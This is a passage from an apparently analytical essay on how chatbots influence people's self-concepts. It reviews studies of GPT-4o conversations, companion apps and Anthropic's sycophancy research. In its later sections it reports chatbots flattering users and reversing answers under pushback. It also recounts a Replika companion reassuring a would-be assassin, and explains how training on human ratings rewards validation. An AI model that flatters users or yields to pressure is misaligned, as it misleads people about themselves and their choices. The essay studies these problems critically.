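People seem to treat AI predictions about themselves in much the same way. Eunhae Lee and colleagues at MIT (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. Those who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. People with a more analytical style of thinking were not detectably less likely to believe the predictions.

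In Yun and colleagues' study, participants rated how much several answers to personal questions sounded like them, without knowing where the answers came from. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8. But answers that the model had written for a person with random values still averaged 3.7, and some participants said they were so general that they could suit anyone. On one question, a man gave the top mark both to the answer written to sound like him and to the one written to sound like his opposite, and said the two didn't contradict each other.

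Maya could run the same check at home. She could ask the chatbot to describe her and two of her friends, remove the names and other giveaways such as jobs and children, and see whether all three can pick out their own descriptions.

### When two judges disagree

Suppose Maya and an adviser each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her, such as whether she will still be volunteering in a year. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Maya gets 60% of such questions right and the adviser gets 70%, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the results would look like this.

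| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maya right | 42 | 18 |
| Maya wrong | 28 | 12 |

Maya and the adviser disagree on 46 questions, and the adviser is right on 28 of those, or about 61%. That is less than the adviser's usual 70%, because Maya's disagreement is some evidence that the adviser is wrong. They agree on 54 questions and are right on 42 of them, so agreement should raise Maya's confidence from 60% to about 78%.

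Now suppose the adviser is a chatbot that only repeats what Maya has told it. It will agree with her on all 100 questions, even though she is right on only 60, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right, however thoughtfully it is worded.

Most real advisers are only partly independent. If the chatbot repeats Maya's view half the time and otherwise judges independently, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 66%. But it disagrees only when it judges independently, so its disagreements are right 61% of the time, just like the independent adviser's. People who use a flattering chatbot should therefore pay more attention to its objections than to its praise.

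Maya will rarely know the real percentages, and her own may vary from question to question. Vazire's results give her a rough guide to which questions she is likely to get right more often. If she is right about her own anxiety 80% of the time and the adviser only 60%, she is right in nearly three quarters of their disagreements. The calculation also assumes that they don't tend to make the same mistakes, but Maya and her sister grew up with the same parents and may have picked up the same wrong ideas about Maya.

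### Questions that prediction doesn't settle

People answer some questions about themselves by making a decision rather than by finding an accurate description. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran points out that a person who wonders what she wants usually thinks about the options, not about herself. Asked whether she wants to leave the law, Maya thinks about night shifts, her savings and the trial in March. She answers by making up her mind, and after that she does want to leave. Even if an adviser had predicted this with 90% confidence, she would still have had to weigh the options and decide.

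Moran calls this the deliberative stance towards oneself, and contrasts it with the theoretical stance, in which a person looks at herself as an observer would. He uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the gaming table, the gambler relies on his resolution as if it could stop him by itself. But it is only as strong as his present commitment to it, so he has to decide again.

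Still, the gambler would be foolish to ignore the evidence. If he has broken nine resolutions, he should leave his bank card with his wife. Predictions matter to Maya for the same reason. Only she can decide to become a nurse, but whether she will finish the course is partly a matter of fact, and the college may know more about that than she does. She also can't decide everything she feels. She may discover, for example, that the thought of another trial makes her feel sick.

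An adviser may also be right about something the person can't yet say for herself. Moran discusses patients who accept an analyst's evidence that they are angry with a dead parent but feel no anger when they think about the parent. Such a patient knows about her anger in roughly the way her analyst does. Moran thinks something is missing until she can express her anger as well as report it.

This is also why the patient preference predictor is less troubling for someone in a coma than for someone who is awake. The unconscious patient can't decide, so a good guess may be the best way left to respect her wishes. If doctors used the same prediction to avoid asking a conscious patient, they would be taking a decision away from her even if the prediction were right.

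L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some choices, such as having a child, give people an experience they couldn't imagine beforehand and also change what they care about. Suppose a very good predictor tells Maya that she would hate her first year of nursing but would later be glad she had done it. She would be glad partly because nursing had changed her, so the present Maya can't tell from the prediction whether she should want to become that person. Paul also worries that someone who makes such a choice purely on other people's reports gives up her own point of view on her life. Paul suggests that people ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become.

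Other people's reports may be more useful than Paul allows. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man than when they had seen his photograph and profile, though most expected the profile to help more. A five-minute date doesn't change anyone's values, so the study doesn't answer Paul's point about becoming a different person. But it suggests that Maya would learn more about the wards from one former lawyer who works there than from a weekend of imagining them.

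An adviser's record of accuracy can also be misleading, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a chatbot tells Maya that she will lose interest in court work, she may prepare less, do badly, and lose interest. To test the chatbot fairly, someone would have to hide some of its predictions from Maya and check whether those came true as often as the ones she read.

### Too little self-trust and too much

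Maya has to give her own view some weight before she can weigh it against anyone else's. The philosopher Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that trusting oneself is much like trusting a friend. It involves thinking well of one's motives and competence, being willing to depend on oneself, and accepting the risk of being let down. Govier thinks autonomy and self-respect require a core of self-trust, though she allows that a person can have too much of it.

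Carolyn McLeod, in *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (2002), emphasises how much self-trust depends on other people. She discusses women whose doctors dismissed what they said about miscarriages or fertility treatment. A patient whose doctors keep doing this may stop believing that she can judge her own situation, and then find it harder to refuse a treatment she doesn't want. Other people would have helped to cause her self-doubt, even though it would look like a private weakness.

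Self-trust is too low when someone gives her own judgment less weight than its track record deserves. One example is the Maya who handled an emergency well but thinks she is useless in a crisis. Another is a woman who asks a chatbot whether a remark hurt her feelings and accepts the answer. Low self-trust also tends to spread to judgments the person has no reason to doubt. If Maya learns that she was wrong about her composure, she has reason to doubt her memory of emergencies, but not her sense that she is tired of the law.

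A person trusts their own view of themselves too much when no evidence from other people can change it. If three colleagues who don't know one another all say that Maya interrupts people, and she concludes that all three are jealous, she is protecting her opinion of herself from the people best placed to correct it. How much self-trust is reasonable depends on the subject, so advising someone to trust herself more in general makes little sense. It would be more useful for Maya to write down some predictions about herself, ask a friend to predict the same things about her, and check six months later whose were more accurate.

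### Deferring to a better judge

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that self-trust leads to trust in others. Everyone has to rely on their own faculties, since they can't check them without using them. But other people have the same kind of faculties, so it would be inconsistent to trust only one's own. Zagzebski holds that if someone concludes, after careful thought, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what another person believes than by working it out herself, she should adopt that person's view. It should then replace her own reasons, not just be added to them.

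The table above shows why this can make sense. If Maya always follows the adviser, she gets 70 questions right. Overruling the adviser whenever she feels strongly would improve her score only if she were right in more than half of those cases, and across all their disagreements she is right in only 39%. Unless her strong feelings are a good sign that she is right, she does better to follow the adviser.

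Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside can no longer notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. A sensible compromise might be to defer on routine questions but keep checking the adviser's record and reasons. Zagzebski's argument also applies only if Maya has good grounds for thinking the adviser judges this kind of question better than she does. Given what researchers have tested so far, she has no such grounds for trusting a chatbot about her career.

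Deferring about values is more controversial. Alison Hills argues that someone who accepts a moral view purely on another person's word may believe something true without understanding why, and will struggle to explain it or apply it to a new case. If Maya decides that caring matters more than winning only because a wise friend says so, she won't know what to do when a patient needs somebody to fight the hospital for him.

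Deferring on values is sometimes still the best thing a person can do. Zagzebski extends her view to moral questions. A man who grew up looking down on his neighbours' religion might be wise to trust a fair-minded friend's judgment over his own feelings while he learns to see things differently. But he has reasons for choosing this friend, and he is trying to reach the point where he no longer needs to defer. He would be much worse off if he took all his values from whoever sounded most confident.

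### Losing the last word on one's own life

People can also defer to others about what happened to them. Osler explains that Eleanor Byrne (2025) uses the term "narrative deference" for cases in which one person takes authority over another's account of an experience central to the other's life story. Sometimes this is unavoidable, as when someone who has lost her memory of an accident has to rely on the people who were there.

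Osler points out that a chatbot wasn't present for a person's past, so it can't fill in a missing memory as a witness could. But it can offer interpretations, and she thinks people may be inclined to defer to them because a chatbot seems like both a conversation partner and an impartial machine. This apparent neutrality can hide stereotypes in the text the model learned from. If a chatbot tells Maya that she is naturally caring, it may be repeating what people have written about women.

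Yun and colleagues' companion paper contains a small example of such an interpretation. A woman told Day that her memory wasn't very good and that she sometimes forgot deep conversations with her partner. Day suggested that her brain might be protecting her from heavy things she was trying to avoid. She replied that this was wild to think about. Day had no evidence for its theory, and many people forget conversations for ordinary reasons. Nothing shows that she adopted the theory, but if she had started to describe herself as someone who avoids painful subjects, she would have been deferring to Day's guess.

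Gaslighting takes its name from the play *Gas Light* and the films based on it, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad. According to Kate Abramson, who wrote a well-known 2014 paper on it and later a book, gaslighters try to make someone feel that her reactions and memories are so unfounded as to be crazy, not merely mistaken. They do this, often without realising it, because they can't bear the possibility of her disagreeing. Beyond winning an argument, a gaslighter wants her to stop being someone whose disagreement counts.

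Regina Fabry's narrative gaslighting aims at a more specific target, a person's confidence that she can tell her own story. As Osler describes it, the other person may dispute what she remembers or accept the events and dispute what she makes of them. Either can leave her open to someone else's version. On Abramson's account, a chatbot without desires couldn't strictly be a gaslighter, because it has no need to silence anyone. A person could still come away from it with the same loss of confidence. (Whether anyone has manipulated her is a further question.)

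It is still acceptable to tell people that they have misremembered or misunderstood their own lives. Suppose Maya remembers handling both emergencies when in fact she froze. Her colleague could say, "I don't think that's how it went. I rang for the ambulance, and Priya was in the room if you want to ask her." He disputes her memory of two afternoons and gives her a way to check his version. Afterwards, she may trust her memory of emergencies less, as she should.

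If Maya's colleague said instead, "You always do this. You can't trust your own memory", he would be asking her to stop relying on the memory she would need to answer him. Such a broad claim can be true and kindly meant, as when a daughter tells her father that his dementia affects what he remembers. But she has evidence for it, and she should still listen when he says he has already eaten. Maya's colleague might be the one misremembering. If the ambulance service had a record of Maya's call, an honest colleague would apologise, while a gaslighter would tell her she was obsessed with proving him wrong.

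## Can a chatbot take another person's part in forming a self-concept?

Maya's colleague can correct her memory because he was in the office when the client collapsed, whereas a chatbot has never been physically present with her. But people also influence one another's self-concepts in ways that don't depend on having witnessed anything. A husband may make his wife more patient by treating her as patient, and two strangers may see themselves as slightly more alike after a good talk. Researchers have started to test whether talking with a chatbot has a similar effect.

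### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, adapted Welker and colleagues' experiment, replacing the other person with a chatbot. Ninety-two Americans recruited online rated how well each of 20 traits described them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve traits were flattering, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were unflattering, such as "cranky" and "stingy". The participants then chatted by text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for nine minutes on average. Half, chosen at random, picked from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half had impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. All participants then rated themselves again.

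To measure the personality the chatbot showed, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. The resulting profile was very favorable, with 87 for trustworthy, 80 for enthusiastic and 9 for jealous. A model's questionnaire answers need not match how it comes across in conversation, but participants' average ratings of the chatbot on the 20 traits correlated at 0.95 with its own.

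Li and colleagues then added up the gaps between each participant and the chatbot on all 20 traits, scoring each trait from 0 to 1. In the personal-topic group, the average total fell from 4.188 before the chat to 3.832 after it. That is a shift towards the chatbot of about 1.8 points per trait on the 100-point scale, from a starting gap of about 21. In the impersonal-topic group, the shift was about 0.8 points per trait, too small to distinguish from no change.

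Li and colleagues found that people who had discussed personal topics also became slightly more alike. Across all possible pairs, the average gap between two people fell from 26.6 to 25.3 points per trait. Yet 33 of these 46 people (72%) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that most were unaware of the influence. They may be right, but the average shift was under two points, so there wasn't much to notice, and some of the 33 may not have shifted.

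The chatbot seldom told people outright what they were like. A keyword search for the 20 traits found them in only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns. Li and colleagues suggest that people instead pick up a partner's personality from the way it talks, and that this affects how they see themselves. But a keyword search would miss a reply such as "You clearly light up when you talk about this", which describes someone as enthusiastic without using the word.

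Participants who talked longer or enjoyed the chat more tended to shift further. But they chose when to stop, and a good mood might lead someone to chat longer, enjoy it more, and then rate herself more kindly, without any of these causing another.

### How much of the shift came from the chatbot?

Izuma and Kakinuma had already shown that people's self-ratings grow more alike when they fill in the same questionnaire twice. Li and colleagues argue that this can't explain their result, because the impersonal-topic group also rated themselves twice and didn't reliably move. But that group moved in the same direction, by nearly half as much, and a null result among 46 people is weak evidence of no change. The difference between the groups, about one point per trait, is a fairer estimate of what the personal conversations added. After Li and colleagues allowed for the length of the chats, a difference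 that large would have arisen by chance about one time in 40.

The evidence that people became more alike is weaker, because the researchers tested this only in the personal-topic group. The increase in similarity could be the effect Izuma and Kakinuma described. The 1,035 pairs also come from 46 people, so the statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is.

A shift towards more flattering self-descriptions could also explain the main result. GPT-4o gave itself high marks for good traits and low marks for bad ones, so anyone who leaves a conversation thinking a little better of herself will have moved closer to its self-ratings. Averaged over both groups, participants' self-ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, with "cranky" dropping from 32 to 26. The personal topics may have encouraged this, since they included people's proudest accomplishment, their most treasured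 memory and what they were most grateful for. Talking about such things might make a person feel less cranky whoever is listening, and so might writing about them in a diary.

The published averages allow a rough check. Participants initially rated themselves a few points above the chatbot on four good traits (generous, organised, affectionate and loyal), so moving towards it would have meant lowering their self-ratings. Their average self-ratings fell on two of these traits and rose on the other two, by 2 points or less each time. This doesn't favour either explanation.

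To separate them, researchers could give the chatbot a personality that isn't just nicer than most people's, such as a reserved and rather disorganised one, and see whether users move towards it. Li and colleagues recommend varying the chatbot's traits. Their experiment had no group that talked to a human or to nobody. It also ended minutes after the chat, whereas in the choice blindness experiments much of the change in people's attitudes had disappeared within a week. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and the result may not hold for newer models with a different manner. So the study gives fair evidence that people describe themselves slightly differently after a personal chat with a chatbot, but only weak evidence that they take on the chatbot's own traits.

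### What might happen over many conversations

Li and colleagues worry that small shifts could add up over months of use. A simple model can illustrate what that would depend on, though nobody has measured the numbers in it.

Suppose Maya rates her own confidence from 0 to 100. In each round, her rating moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the chatbot's picture of her and a fraction *c* of the way towards θ, the rating supported by evidence from the rest of her life, such as how her trials go and what her colleagues say.

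In the first case, a chatbot has a fixed persona *p*, and every user drifts towards it. If Maya's current rating is *s*, her next one is *s* + *a*(*p* − *s*) + *c*(θ − *s*). Her rating stops changing when the two pulls balance, at (*ap* + *c*θ)/(*a* + *c*). With *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, her final rating is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the chatbot's persona and one-third on the evidence from her own life.

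If a chatbot returns Maya's own view of herself plus a little flattery, *b*, her next rating is *s* + *ab* + *c*(θ − *s*), and over many rounds it settles at θ + *ab*/*c*. With the same values of *a* and *c*, her final rating is too high by twice the flattery in each round.

The table shows where Maya and a shyer friend would end up if the fixed persona is 80 and the flattery is 5 points. The evidence supports a rating of 50 for Maya and 20 for the friend. The last two rows show what happens if both give much less attention to the rest of their lives.

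| | Maya (evidence: 50) | Her friend (evidence: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed persona, *c* = 0.1 | 70 | 60 |
| Flattery, *c* = 0.1 | 60 | 30 |
| Fixed persona, *c* = 0.02 | 77 | 75 |
| Flattery, *c* = 0.02 | 100 | 70 |

The fixed persona makes people's views of themselves more alike. Maya and her friend should be 30 points apart, but they end up 10 apart, or 3 if they pay little attention to anything else. Flattery keeps them 30 points apart but gives both an inflated view of themselves. The fixed persona can't push anyone past 80, whereas the effect of flattery grows without limit as *c* falls to zero. If Maya ignored all other evidence, she would gain a point every round until she reached the top of the scale.

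Swann's experiments suggest that a real person who is sure of herself would hardly change her self-concept, and that Maya would stop believing a chatbot whose praise became absurd. The evidence from the rest of her life is also not always sound, since it includes her family's habit of treating her as the carer. The value of *a* is probably too high, because Li and colleagues' personal-topic group closed less than a tenth of the gap between themselves and the chatbot, even if the chatbot caused the whole shift.

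Li and colleagues' data fit the flattery version slightly better in one respect. If a fixed persona were pulling people towards it, those who started further away should move further. They found no reliable sign of this, though they could easily have missed it with 92 people.

The risk that self-concepts become more uniform depends on how many people talk to the same persona. Li and colleagues point out that friends also grow alike, but in small and varied groups, whereas millions of people use the same chatbot. This worry applies best to general assistants that most people leave on their default settings. Character.AI, where users create characters for themselves and others to talk to, had 18 million characters by 2025. For a user who picks a character she already resembles, hearing her own views repeated is a greater risk than uniformity.

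### Borrowed words

In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (2025), Fan and Liu followed people for longer. Sixteen Chinese adults with mild or moderate distress talked to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, twice a week for four weeks and kept a diary about it. The share of their words that overlapped with the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. They referred back to its earlier remarks nearly three times as often, and scored higher on a questionnaire about how much meaning they found in difficult experiences. In the last week, a quarter of them noted that the chatbot had given them a fresh way of seeing a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive.

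It is hard to tell how much of this Ernie Bot caused. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how the sixteen participants would have felt after a month of writing about their troubles on their own. One gave much of the credit to the typing, which had forced them to organise their thoughts. Overlapping words don't show who borrowed from whom, and the overlap would rise anyway if people kept returning to the same problem. Still, several participants described adopting the chatbot's way of putting things, and Taylor would say that this is how people normally learn the language they use to describe themselves.

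In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each story, still in the first person, using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. Because the model rewrote the whole story, participants had less choice than someone who borrows a phrase and decides where to use it.

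Most participants felt less bad after reading the new version. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.61 points closer than their own text to the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 points less true to who they were now and 1.93 points less their own. The last result is unsurprising, because any text somebody else wrote feels less like one's own. Their objections are more informative. One said the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another objected to the words "I commit", because committing is hard and they weren't confident enough to say it. Korsgaard would sympathise with that objection, since nobody else can make a person's commitments, even by writing them in the first person.

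Other participants liked the gap between their present and ideal selves. One felt that reading the new version aloud was like promising to do what it said. This resembles the Michelangelo phenomenon, except that a partner also gives someone chances to practise, while the rewrite gave participants only a description. A student whose visa kept him from visiting his family said the rewrite made him feel inadequate because it called for steps he couldn't take.

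Yang and colleagues' participants could object because they knew which words were theirs. In the choice blindness experiments, researchers presented altered answers as the participants' own, and people often accepted and defended them. Someone who has used a chatbot's phrase long enough to forget where it came from may similarly accept and defend it as their own.

### A chatbot that claims to be you

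If people resist a story because it isn't theirs, a chatbot that sounds like them might be more convincing. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 180 people in *Talking to an AI Mirror*. Participants first comforted an imaginary friend in a text conversation. For two-thirds of them, the researchers then built a "self-clone", a chatbot that copied their writing style and presented itself as their future self. Half of the clones also copied the participant's way of comforting people. The other third of participants talked to an ordinary counselling chatbot.

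Shirvani and colleagues measured how engaged people felt, not what they believed about themselves. When they compared all the participants, the clones had no reliable advantage over the counsellor. An advantage appeared only among the 64 people, out of 120, who had found their clone believable. The researchers compared these people with everyone in the counsellor group. That comparison is lopsided because people who find a clone believable may be the sort who would get on well with any chatbot.

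The people who didn't believe in their clones are more interesting for the self-concept. Some had a low opinion of themselves and couldn't accept the kind, wise person on the screen. One wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person". This fits Swann's view that people with negative self-views distrust praise, and it suggests that they distrust it even when it comes in their own voice. Others stopped believing when the clone lacked information about things that had happened to them, so copying a person's style was evidently not enough.

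### Trying out a self in private

The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger sees opportunities in companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (2026), she describes how users can try out sides of themselves that they would be embarrassed to show other people, play an idealised version of themselves, or play someone else altogether, without being judged or hurting anyone. They may also discover something about themselves that they had suppressed.

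People do use chatbots in roles that other people usually fill. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 posts from Character.AI's forum on Reddit, using a language model to sort most of them. About 13% of the posts described looking for friendship, romance or family, and about 11% described using characters to express or manage emotions. One user had made the members of a rock band into an adoptive family. Another, a lesbian, sometimes played out romances with male characters, and explained that she wasn't the character she was playing. As her remark suggests, role-play may have no more effect on someone's self-concept than acting in a play. The posts come from enthusiasts describing their own use, so they show what some people do with the characters but not how it changes them.

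Trying out a self with a chatbot can answer some questions better than others. Maya could use one to rehearse telling the partner at her firm that he took credit for her work. She might find that she enjoys it, and that her sister was wrong to think she dislikes fighting. This would be good evidence about what she likes, but much weaker evidence about whether she can keep her nerve in the partner's office, where he could answer back and make her next year at the firm unpleasant.

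Privacy also helps people to be candid. Osler cites research suggesting that some people would rather tell something embarrassing to a chatbot than to a person. One participant in Fan and Liu's study told Ernie Bot things they couldn't tell friends. Another said that it can be awkward in Chinese culture to talk about personal struggles, and that with a chatbot "you're not burdening anyone". A participant in Shirvani and colleagues' study had at times been more honest with the chatbot than with a therapist. A person may therefore have told a chatbot things that none of her friends know, although her friends have seen how she acts and the chatbot hasn't.

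Osler thinks chatbots might help lonely people in particular. She draws on the philosopher Sarah Drews Lucas, who follows Hannah Arendt in describing loneliness as partly not appearing to others as a particular person. If nobody ever responds to what people say about themselves, they may lose their sense of who they are. A chatbot at least responds to what they say and asks about it.

How much a chatbot can help depends on what the person lacks. Suppose a gay teenager lives in a town where he has only ever heard contemptuous descriptions of people like him. A chatbot could give him a better vocabulary, and that could matter a great deal even if it would have given the same words to anyone. It could also fail him by repeating stereotypes from its training text. Either way, it can't give him recognition in Taylor's sense, which comes from people who might have withheld it. If the teenager wants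 to know whether anyone would like him once they knew he was gay, he could learn that from one friend's reaction but not from a chatbot's warmth.

### A listener that doesn't object

People usually meet some resistance when they tell others their own story. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but would doubt it if Osler called herself a quiet one. Leuenberger worries that companion chatbots offer too little resistance. If a user is cruel to one, it tends not to get angry or defend itself, so he may not realise that he was cruel, or may even feel encouraged. The chatbot also can't watch how he treats other people, or ask them about it.

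Both are reasons to doubt what a chatbot says about someone, but the missing resistance seems more serious than the one-sided information. A therapist also relies mostly on what the patient tells her, but she can still do a great deal of good because she notices when the story doesn't add up and is prepared to say so. Leuenberger agrees that talking to a chatbot can help people uncover their own inconsistencies, much as keeping a diary can, though the user has to be willing to see them.

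Character.AI users can also remove a character's resistance. Ma and colleagues describe people who edit a reply that goes against what they want, or delete it and ask for another. This is harmless if the user and the character are writing a story together. But if a man wants to know whether he behaved badly towards his brother, and keeps asking for new answers until one says he didn't, he learns how to get that answer but still doesn't know whether it is true.

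Chatbot characters do not always please their users. One user described a role-play in which a cheating partner said the user hadn't been enough for him, and the user thought the character had picked up on their low self-esteem. That reply offered plenty of resistance, but it was no more likely to be accurate than flattery. To be useful, resistance has to be based on evidence about the person, such as a fact they have left out or a contradiction in what they have said.

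Osler's most alarming example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin, and Sarai, the "girlfriend" he had created on the companion app Replika, reassured him about his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. We can't tell from one case whether he would have acted differently without the app, but almost any human girlfriend would have argued with him or alerted someone.

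Osler's other worry, narrative deference, is that users have too little control over a chatbot rather than too much. The two problems can reinforce each other. Maya might describe her week in a way that makes her look timid, get back a fluent account of her timidity, and take it for a second opinion. Because she doesn't notice that her own description shaped the reply, she gives it more authority than she would give her own first thoughts.

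In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Leuenberger identifies one risk as a mismatch between a user's beliefs and experiences. A man whose chatbot companion expresses delight at all his stories may arrive at a dinner party expecting to be good company. If the other guests look at their phones, he can revise his opinion of himself, which will hurt, or decide that people are dull and go home to his companion. The second choice lowers *c* in the model above and makes the next dinner party harder.

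*Encountering Generative AI* (2025), a preprint based on interviews with 16 young adults in Norway, found a similar tension. ChatGPT could help users make sense of their lives, but it could also take the place of other people and of the users' own deliberation. Whether it does so probably depends on whom they would otherwise have talked to, and it displaces very little for someone who has nobody to call.

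### A companion that belongs to a company

Some of what people believe about themselves depends on what they do for others. Maya can't be a loyal friend without a friend who sometimes needs her at an inconvenient moment. Leuenberger argues that commitment, vulnerability and getting through difficult periods give much of the value to a relationship, and also give value to the part of a person's identity that rests on it. A companion chatbot requires none of this. Its user can switch it off when she has had enough, and it will respond just as warmly when she returns the next week. It may tell her that she is loyal, but she can't show it loyalty in a way that requires much sacrifice.

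Leuenberger adds that people who get used to a partner that needs no empathy may bring less of it to their human relationships. This worry is reasonable, but she offers it as a possibility, and a chatbot could have the opposite effect on a woman who practises difficult conversations with it before having them with her husband.

The lack of commitment is mutual, because the companion belongs to a company that can change it, restrict it or shut it down. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025. Its maker, Luka, upset many of them with updates that altered their chatbots' "personality", and some called the experience heartbreaking. Unlike the woman who lost her NeuroVista implant, these users still had the product, but it no longer behaved like the companion they knew.

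Friends also change and leave, sometimes without explaining why. Leuenberger answers that both people in a working human relationship are invested in it, whereas neither the chatbot nor the company returns the user's attachment. That is true of good friendships, but a lonely person may reasonably reply that she has none to compare with the chatbot.

Another difference matters more for the self-concept. Suppose a man has come to think of himself as witty because his Replika always responded to his jokes with delight. After an update, it replies politely to the same jokes and changes the subject. If an old friend had stopped laughing, he might wonder whether his jokes had become unkind or whether he had told them too often. The friend's reaction would be worth thinking about because it would probably have something to do with him. The Replika's reaction changed because of an update that had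 nothing to do with him, so he now has to wonder whether its earlier delight had anything to do with him either.

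## What happens to people's judgment when they ask a chatbot about their own choices?

Many people who talk to a chatbot about their lives want advice rather than companionship, such as whether to take a job or whether they owe their brother an apology. The answer may affect what they do and how they feel. It may also affect what they believe about themselves, because making a choice often involves judging what kind of person you are. Someone deciding whether to retrain as a nurse, for example, needs some view of whether they would be a good one. So far, researchers have studied the effects on choices and moods much more than those on self-concept.

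### How often people ask, and how often they get flattery

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how common these questions are. It uses a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

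To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model read the conversations and judge whether the replies were sycophantic. The model checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because relationships are a common topic, they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. For example, Claude might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

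Anthropic partly attributes the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pressure from users. People disputed Claude's answers in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. But the extra pushback explains very little of the difference between topics. If pushback had the same effect everywhere, six more disputed conversations in every hundred would add only about half a sycophantic conversation. Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel, which Anthropic also mentions, is probably a bigger problem.

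Anthropic then created artificial conversations in which users pushed back about their relationships, and used them to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers tested each model by giving it part of a real conversation in which an earlier version had been sycophantic, and presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also did better across other topics. Anthropic can't say how much the new training conversations helped, because much else changed between versions. Claude also graded the answers, so the grading may have missed kinds of flattery that Claude models tend not to recognise.

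Two of Anthropic's examples concern people's self-concepts. One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another user wanted praise for their writing, then asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 gave an extremely flattering answer, while Mythos Preview declined because it didn't have enough information.

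### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy can arise from the way developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a common method. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the preference model. If people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, the preference model learns to count agreement as part of a good answer. (Developers now also train models on written principles, but human ratings still play a central role.)

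Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a chatbot much more likely to validate its users. Suppose raters choose a validating answer over an equally good frank one 55% of the time, so the preference model learns to score validation slightly higher. For each question, the chatbot drafts four answers, each equally likely to be validating or frank, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The user gets a frank answer only if all four drafts are frank, which happens one time in 16, so a 55% preference among raters leads to validation 94% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the effect would usually be weaker.

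People often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged them. Without knowing which was which, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, where chance would predict a third. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice. Similarly, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

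*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users said about flattery from chatbots and found that many considered it irritating rather than harmful. Only about 0.26% worried that it could distort how people see themselves, perhaps because it seldom does, or because people whose self-concept has become inflated are unlikely to notice.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model rewards answers that take over a user's judgment, for example by giving a direct verdict when someone asks it to make a moral decision for them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 replies to each, and used a standard Claude preference model to pick the best. Picking from more drafts didn't much change how common these answers were, so this preference model didn't amplify the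 problem, unlike in the example above, but didn't correct it either.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people's judgment. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 questions and statements and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted against all of these writers, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

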